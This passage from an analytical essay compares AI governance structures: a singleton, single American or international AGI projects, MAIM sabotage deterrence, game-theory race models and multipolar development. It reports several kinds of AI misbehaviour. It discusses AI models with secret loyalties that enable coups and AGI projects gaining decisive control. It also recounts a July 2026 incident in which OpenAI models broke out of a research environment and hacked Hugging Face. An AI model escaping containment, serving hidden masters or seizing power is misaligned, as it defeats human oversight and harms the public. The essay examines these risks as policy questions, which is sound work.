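Wohlforth thought American dominance ended great-power rivalry in a similar way, by making the contest hopeless for everyone else. But the United States of the 1990s was far from a singleton, since it could not tax other countries or stop China from growing. By Monteiro's definition, a world with a singleton would not be unipolar. The calm of the 1990s is therefore evidence about a much weaker kind of dominance than the one Bostrom had in mind.

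The two also differ in how long they might last. On Toft's dating, American dominance faded after about 25 years, while Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. A permanent singleton would avoid the dangerous period that Organski expected when a challenger catches up with the leader, but it would remove the usual remedies for bad government. Bostrom notes that a badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors, face foreign intervention, or borrow better ideas from its neighbors. Under a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket," none of this could happen.

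Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, citing the growth of human organization from bands of hunters to states and regional alliances. The trend is less clear than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, but none of these happened.

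Some people who worry about AI expect one side to become dominant anyway, and in 2026 they debated what that side should do next. One view is that it should stop making its AI more capable for a long time, perhaps generations, because fear of a rival is the main excuse for racing and a dominant side would no longer have that excuse. It would still need AI to keep others from building dangerous weapons or more powerful AI, but people could probably trust an AI with that job sooner than with designing a smarter successor, because the job is narrower.

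This plan's weakness is that the winners would have to choose to stop. They would have become rich and powerful by making AI more capable, and nobody could force them to stop. The AI that kept the peace would also have to be strong enough to defeat any government that tried to switch it off, so people would have to trust it a great deal even if its job were narrow.

### One American project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, according to Tong's Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The newsletter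 Hyperdimensional complained in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the commission had barely explained its first recommendation, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A writer for Lawfare, a website on national security law, objected that a secret central project would concentrate power, when democracy depends on spreading it out.

More recent calls for government control are mostly about who owns the companies. President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). In October, Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*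 (2026), Adam Thierer responded to such calls by arguing that people make the same demand in every major technological revolution.

Public ownership would not necessarily produce a single project. The American government owns both laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, and it founded the second, at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the first, at Los Alamos. It could similarly own several AI companies and let them compete.

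### One international project

The most detailed plan for an international project is in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

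The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own. Outsiders that also stopped would get a share of the profits and cheap but restricted access to the models, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill would allow China to join later, because he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

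His model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, so it founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, which required some European votes. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had that share, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small.

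Intelsat shows that the United States can share control of an important technology that it could have kept to itself. But Intelsat never had to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival system, and MacAskill's project could not work without doing so. If China stayed out, the project would still be in a race, although its lead might be larger.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could protect its members' independence by building its own frontier models. The partnership would give its members more influence, but it would also add a competitor to the race that MacAskill wants to end.

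MacAskill has become less sure of his plan. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he now expects AI to speed up its own development less dramatically than he once did, and thinks it more likely that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for an emergency monopoly. He still considers an international project the best feasible option, but Forethought does not plan to pursue this line of research further.

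### Why one project might not slow the race

The most careful analysis of an American or Western project is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). In it, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain this is.

They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, as the two nuclear laboratories did. Government rules could also restrain several companies without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They leave open whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

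The effect on China matters more. Hadshar and Davidson argue that speeding up American development can reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead can afford to slow down later. But an American merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. In the example above, three American companies gained nine and a half months by pooling their chips. If three equal Chinese developers did the same, they would gain just as much, and the American lead would still be eight months.

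The merger could also slow the Americans down by adding bureaucracy and reducing innovation, or provoke China to interfere, for instance by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. Politics might be a bigger problem, because a government that created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain to voters why the project should pause, even with a long lead.

This depends on how strongly China would respond. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that it may lack the chips to keep up, and according to Segal's figures it had only a fifth of America's computing power in 2025. But a merger helps a country by concentrating the chips it already has. If China's chips are spread over more developers than America's, China may gain more from a merger, even though it has fewer chips.

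Hadshar and Davidson think the weights of a single project would be harder to steal but more tempting, and that attackers might strike sooner, before the project had its defenses in place. The stronger defenses would probably keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states, but not necessarily from China. The Manhattan Project supports this view. It was a single secret project under military guard, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

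If merging were inevitable, a single project would still make sense, because it would be better to merge early and well. Some people expect rising costs to leave room for only one developer. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and governments can work closely with several companies, as they do with arms manufacturers. These are good reasons to doubt that a merger is inevitable, though the revenue argument implies that the number of developers may fall.

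### Power over everyone else

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. If there is only one project, nobody outside it has both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. The project also has less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor will sell better ones, so everyone else has weaker AI. And it will probably be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

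These conditions make a coup easier. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government tried to take power, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove the need for that cooperation if it obeyed whoever controlled it. Hadshar and Davidson are especially worried about secret loyalties. Someone might train a model to serve everyone normally while secretly working for one person, and a single project would have fewer independent experts to notice. Nobody has carried out a coup this way, so the research rests on reasoning about how it could happen, and nobody can say how likely it is.

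Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on how dangerous they think AI itself is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals below 10 percent. Suppose a merger reduced that danger by a fifth but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points. If the original danger is 10 percent, the merger lowers it by only 2 points, less than the added risk of dictatorship. If it is 50 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points, which outweighs the added risk. Someone much more frightened of AI can therefore accept most of their analysis and still want one project. But Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the danger from AI significantly, and if they are right, even a pessimist would gain little from one.

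MacAskill and Hadshar take the argument further in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If researchers can make AI do what its owners want, the first project to build AGI decides whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the project may get a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and keep anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and how much the project needs outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar consider this a serious possibility but do not predict it.

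A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch it and can take it over. MacAskill and Hadshar would still rather have several democratic governments run the AGI project together. They argue that nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power, and that a government would seize a successful company anyway, in haste and without its allies. But a company is safer only because its government is stronger. If a government runs the project itself, the only restraints on it are its courts, voters and rival states, and a superintelligent AI might weaken all of them.

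They also accept that a coalition of democracies would exclude most people. In their view, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. This is a good argument that dictatorship is the worst outcome, but it is less convincing to the people left out, since MacAskill's nine founding countries have fewer than a tenth of the world's people.

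### Whether the rules would hold

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but she proposes safeguards in case it does. Researchers would have to report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

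These rules would help most with honest mistakes, such as a warning that never reaches the top. She cites an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The rules would do less against a president or director who wanted to misuse the project. The people planning how to respond to a power grab would belong to the organization they might have to resist. Congress could take the project to court, but a court order would not stop people who already controlled an AI-run army.

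MacAskill's safeguards rely more on voting rules and foreign partners. The United States would get 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders together 15 percent, and countries that follow the rules 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to new members, including companies. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

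The draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the second condition, the consent of six founders. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought all the shares for sale, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. If the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States' 52 percent of all shares would give it 67.5 percent of the vote, just over two-thirds, and it could make every major decision by itself. Restoring the second condition would protect the allies by preventing this.

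Voting rules are of little use if the United States can take the project over, and half of the data centers would be there. MacAskill therefore wants to give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centers. He would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. He concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Alternatively, each country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The split key protects the weights only until the founders combine their parts to run the model. After that, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights.

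Hadshar and Davidson would rather stop any developer from getting that far ahead. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes another alternative to a single state project, letting people around the world invest in AI companies that operate under government rules. Both approaches need a government willing to enforce the rules against its most valuable companies, and investors abroad would have little recourse if it stopped enforcing them.

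The history of American promises to allies is mixed. In 1964 the United States agreed to renegotiate the Intelsat agreements, expecting to have its votes capped, and in 1973 it accepted a cap of 40 percent. The atomic bomb is a worse precedent. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation between the two countries after the war. In 1946 Congress barred sharing atomic secrets with any country, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. AGI would probably be more like the bomb, which gave the United States a military monopoly, than like Intelsat's satellites, which gave it influence.

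## Two AI powers: the United States and China

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the two-power contest that followed was the kind Waltz thought safest. Some of his reasoning applies if the United States and China are the two AI powers. Each knows who its main rival is, and neither can count on a third state to contain the other, because no third state has comparable AI.

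Waltz's ranking of dangers carries over less well to AI. He preferred overreaction to miscalculation because he thought overreaction mostly wasted money. In AI, overreaction means racing, and a hurried developer may build a system that nobody can control, which would harm both sides. By the 1980s Waltz also attributed much of the peace to nuclear weapons, and AI may weaken nuclear deterrence. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of progress and might be able to find the submarines that guarantee retaliation.

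Power may also shift faster. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. The trailing state would then foresee a deep decline and have only one opponent to beat, the situation Copeland thought most dangerous.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this fear of falling behind could keep the peace. In their view, no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and harm everyone. Other states would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start.

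They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers and did not need a treaty to take effect.

Sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first read a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data, so that the finished model performs poorly for no clear reason. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

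For this to work, each side has to see what the other is building. Besides espionage, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a data center's code and report only whether it followed the rules. Data centers also have to stay vulnerable to attack. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both sides to agree not to try, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. Each side also has to know what would provoke the other. The main red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

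They call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy", although most of it concerns two superpowers. The name partly fits, because a state with good hackers or missiles can sabotage a project even if it builds no leading AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a project, because it cannot otherwise compete. More potential saboteurs make a secret bid for dominance less likely to succeed, but they also increase the number of governments that might attack by mistake.

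### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little extra reason to stop racing, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival has to spend money on defenses and its refusal to negotiate shows what it intends.

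This reply shows how threats might slow a race, but not that they would prevent one. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and success is worth twenty times that. A 10 percent chance of getting past the saboteurs would be worth $400 billion, so the project would still pay. To deter it, sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed, or the threat would have to include something worse than losing the project.

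Missile strikes would be worse, but a threat to launch them is hard to believe. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on cyberattacks and think missiles are probably unnecessary. But developers may learn to stop cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that only missiles would then be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

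The United States and China may also fail to detect each other's progress accurately. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts can also underestimate a rival. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it depended on better algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centers.

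Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. They are right that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. But a declared policy of attacking suspicious projects makes each mistake about a rival's project more dangerous.

Red lines are also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI development has no comparable event, and Delaney adds that a state could expand its projects so gradually that its rival never finds a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without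 saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example is weak, because destroying a power grid is a single obvious attack, while a company can hand its research over to AI a little at a time.

Time may also be short. David Abecassis, who proposed changes to the scheme in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years.

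Mazarr's most serious objection is that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, so they cannot use the long peace of the Cold War as evidence that MAIM would be stable. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

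The historical cases of sabotage are not reassuring either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case a stronger state or alliance attacked a program whose owner could not do the same in return, so none of them shows how two equal, nuclear-armed rivals would behave. North Korea also built its weapons despite the sabotage.

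Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide, disperse and harden their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM requires the opposite, that AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. The choice between these approaches depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, so that no single moment gives one side control. That would leave little reason to threaten sabotage, but if he is wrong, hardened data centers would make it harder to stop a state that was about to dominate the rest.

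Delaney's rough estimates are a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these put the chance of all three at about 25 percent. They are one analyst's guesses, but all three steps together can be unlikely even if each is likely on its own.

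### When self-interest favors a pause

Game theorists have tried to work out what two self-interested states would do. Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other, which leaves both worse off. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, see the threat of sabotage as the solution.

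Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to get superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses is slower but causes no catastrophe if it wins.

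Their formulas give thresholds for the case where the two states are equal, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence requires. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time instead of 50. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between the two figures, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

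Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes pausing more attractive, because racing is less likely to decide the contest. If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Unequal states can instead get stuck with the leader pausing and the other state racing to overtake it. This happens if the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

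These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, so each state gives up very little by pausing. In a real moratorium, nobody would build it. If a state valued that outcome no more than losing the race to a rival that builds superintelligence safely, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to about 5.7.

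Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. They cite expert statements, polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the polls don't measure how worried China's leaders are.

### Why Tan expects a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In his model two states are developing AGI, and either can deploy it first. With probability π the system is safe and the first state gets its value, V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deploying also costs I. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

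Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state should deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, its value is 5 and deploying it costs 1. The table shows each state's expected payoff for two sizes of catastrophe.

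| | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −1 | −5 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −4 | −8 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deploying first has a negative expected payoff, but that payoff is still 3 higher than if the rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". When a catastrophe means a loss of 20, the region runs from 1.25 to 6.25, and a larger loss widens it.

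Tan's clearest point is the comparison with nuclear weapons. A state that holds back from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. It loses nothing by waiting, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive attacking becomes. In the AGI race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The race gets worse if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example with a catastrophe of 20, a state that gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's system a 75 percent chance would deploy even if the system were almost worthless, to stop the rival from deploying first.

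Tan proposes to change the payoffs. If the second state were guaranteed about 44 percent of the prize in that example, the suicide region would disappear. A state could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system, but the full bond would be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that for a global disaster. Both remedies also need an authority that two superpowers would obey.

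### What the rival does while a state waits

The hopeful and pessimistic results differ mainly in what they assume happens when a state waits. Tan assumes the rival will go ahead, so waiting does not reduce the danger. Roussel and his co-authors allow both states to pause, and if both do, there is no danger of catastrophe.

In the table, each state gets 0 if neither deploys, which is better than the −1 it gets by deploying first. A state that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. With a catastrophe of 20, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 25 percent, and with a catastrophe of 40, if it thinks that chance is below 62.5 percent. If the rival might also wait, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait, which reverses Tan's main result.

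Tan defends his assumption by saying his model describes a race already underway, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the choice before the race begins and finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The distinction is reasonable, but the United States and China could still change what they expect of each other.

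Monitoring would help them do so. Tan accepts that a state has no reason to rush if it can see that its rival is far from deploying. But monitoring could also make the state that is behind sprint if it learns that the other is almost ready. He also doubts that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would slow the race, since it would only raise each side's estimate of the damage. On the figures above, a warning shot could slow the race if it also convinced each government that the other was frightened enough to stop.

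### The power-transition reading

Organski and other power transition theorists think war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up, so a large and lasting American lead in AI should keep the peace. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the prospect of such a lead would provoke an attack. Both could be right, because the challenger has reason to act quickly before its rival gains the lead and little hope of success afterward. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable.

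*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits the study of AI because it explains national power by population, economic output and political capacity, and AI may change all three. The effect depends on which country gains more. In the earlier example, a leader growing at 2 percent a year and a challenger growing at 6 percent spent about ten years near parity. If AI added four percentage points to the challenger's growth alone, that period would shrink to about five years. If it added four points to the leader's growth alone, the challenger would stop catching up. If both gained four points, the period would last about eleven years. AI that can replace workers would also make China's much larger population less of an advantage.

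### Bargaining while there are two

RAND researchers think at least some cooperation would leave both countries better off, but that achieving it would take deliberate diplomacy. Promises about how a country would use superintelligence are hard to trust. Delaney notes that the United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was dominant.

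An agreement to limit development is easier to enforce while the two countries are still roughly equal, because each can respond if the other cheats. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that they start by sharing the locations of their large data centers and the abilities of their unreleased models. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Missile limits are easier to verify than limits on AI models, however, because a country can destroy a missile in front of inspectors but can't reliably prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore wants limits on training in place before anyone has a model dangerous enough to need deleting.

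He also thinks an agreement will become harder to reach as AI spreads. Today the United States and China lead in both AI and world politics, so they could make a deal and each bring in its allies. If more countries develop advanced AI, more governments will have to agree, and the two leaders will find it harder to bring in any that aren't closely aligned with them.

The spread could be quick. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the slower rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the faster one, which many countries could afford.

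Barnett's claim is an argument rather than a finding. Roussel and his co-authors also expect that more states would make pausing less attractive, but they have not modeled this. The history of nuclear weapons supports both the hope for a two-power deal and the worry about its limits. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and most countries joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

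## Several independent AI developers

Barnett treats the spread of advanced AI as a reason to reach a two-power deal quickly. Others welcome the spread, at least among companies. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, called the state of the industry "Goldilocks", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Five large American companies were competing to build the best models and kept overtaking each other. In his full statement, reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), Sacks took this as evidence against the prediction that one AI would improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

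He mainly argued that several strong companies would make it harder for corporate and state power to ally and use AI for censorship and control, which he thought was the most likely bad outcome. He conceded that the market might still shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

### Sacks and Amodei on centralizing AI

A year later Sacks was publicly arguing with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) traces the dispute to a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. A guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied this. Sacks also accused the company of using fear of AI to win regulations that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

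Amodei replied that the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and distributing it widely is a false one. He compared fair rules to courts, which protect weak people better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic favors rules that slow the leading companies and spare the rest. For example, California's AI safety law exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and he wants tests that are stricter for the best models than for those behind them.

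Sacks answered that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He expected any agency that approves models to create long queues and hold the United States back against China. *分散还是集中* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, adds that Sacks cited the economist George Stigler, whose theory was that an industry can bend regulation to its own benefit because it is organized and the public is not.

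Sacks and Amodei disagree mainly about what would reduce the number of developers. Sacks blames regulation. Amodei blames the cost of computing power, since models improve as developers spend more on training them, and he thinks open-weight models only shift power toward whoever owns the most chips. Both could be right. If Amodei's rules worked as he describes, they would narrow the gaps between companies and leave more of them near the top. But a challenger would lose its exemption from the rules just as it caught up, and by then a company with good lobbyists might have influenced them.

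Sacks says less about accidents. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he left safety to the developers and said that fear of AI was becoming a panic. His case for several companies therefore needs additional arguments from people who worry more about what the AI itself might do.

### What competitors add to safety

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single project would do less red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) than many developers and users do between them. A single project would also be a single point of failure, and it would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it. The essay claims only that the dangers of having one developer deserve more attention, not that having several would be safer overall. It concedes that with many developers, dangerous tools may spread, somebody may always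 be tempted to seize control, and each may act in its own interest until all are worse off.

Developers can check each other's power because customers can switch between them, a restraint that Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project would not face. But governments are customers too, and they can also switch when a developer refuses a request. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, the Pentagon could look for a more willing supplier. Having several developers therefore restrains a government only if most of them refuse the same requests.

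Independent developers can also expose each other's failures. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, and Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. But competitors can usually test only what a company releases. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and added controls. Competitors could learn from the incident, but they could not have caught the problem in advance.

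Finally, with several independent developers, the world does not depend on one design. If all developers relied on a single training method and it had a hidden flaw, they would have no alternative.

Only one of these reasons, the check on power, appears in Deutsch and Singer, whose definition of stability required that no nation dominate. Cold War rivals gained little by publishing faults in each other's weapons. Deutsch and Singer's argument also didn't depend on differences in design between the great powers, and would work just as well if they all had identical armies.

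The arguments for multipolar stability apply only partly to AI developers. Cross-cutting ties exist in AI, since Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it. The argument about divided attention does not apply, because a company that trains a better model gets ahead of all its competitors at once.

### Draws from an urn

The main objection to having several developers is that each project that builds AGI adds another chance of catastrophe. The objection borrows an image from Bostrom, who compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black one would destroy the civilization that drew it. If a single uncontrollable system is enough for a catastrophe, as few projects as possible should build AGI, even if none of them is in a hurry.

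Suppose three projects each have a 0.9 chance of building a system that people can control, and that they succeed or fail independently. If every system has to be safe, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If two safe systems can contain an unsafe third, the chance rises to about 0.97, which is the chance that all three projects succeed (0.729) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243).

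| Chance that each project is safe | What a good outcome requires | 1 project | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | every system safe | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | a safe majority | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | every system safe | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | a safe majority | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

If every system has to be safe, more projects always make a safe outcome less likely. If a majority is enough, more projects help only when each is more likely to be safe than not. As the number of projects grows, the share of safe systems approaches each project's chance of being safe. So many projects are safer, roughly, when that chance is higher than the share of safe systems needed to contain the unsafe ones.

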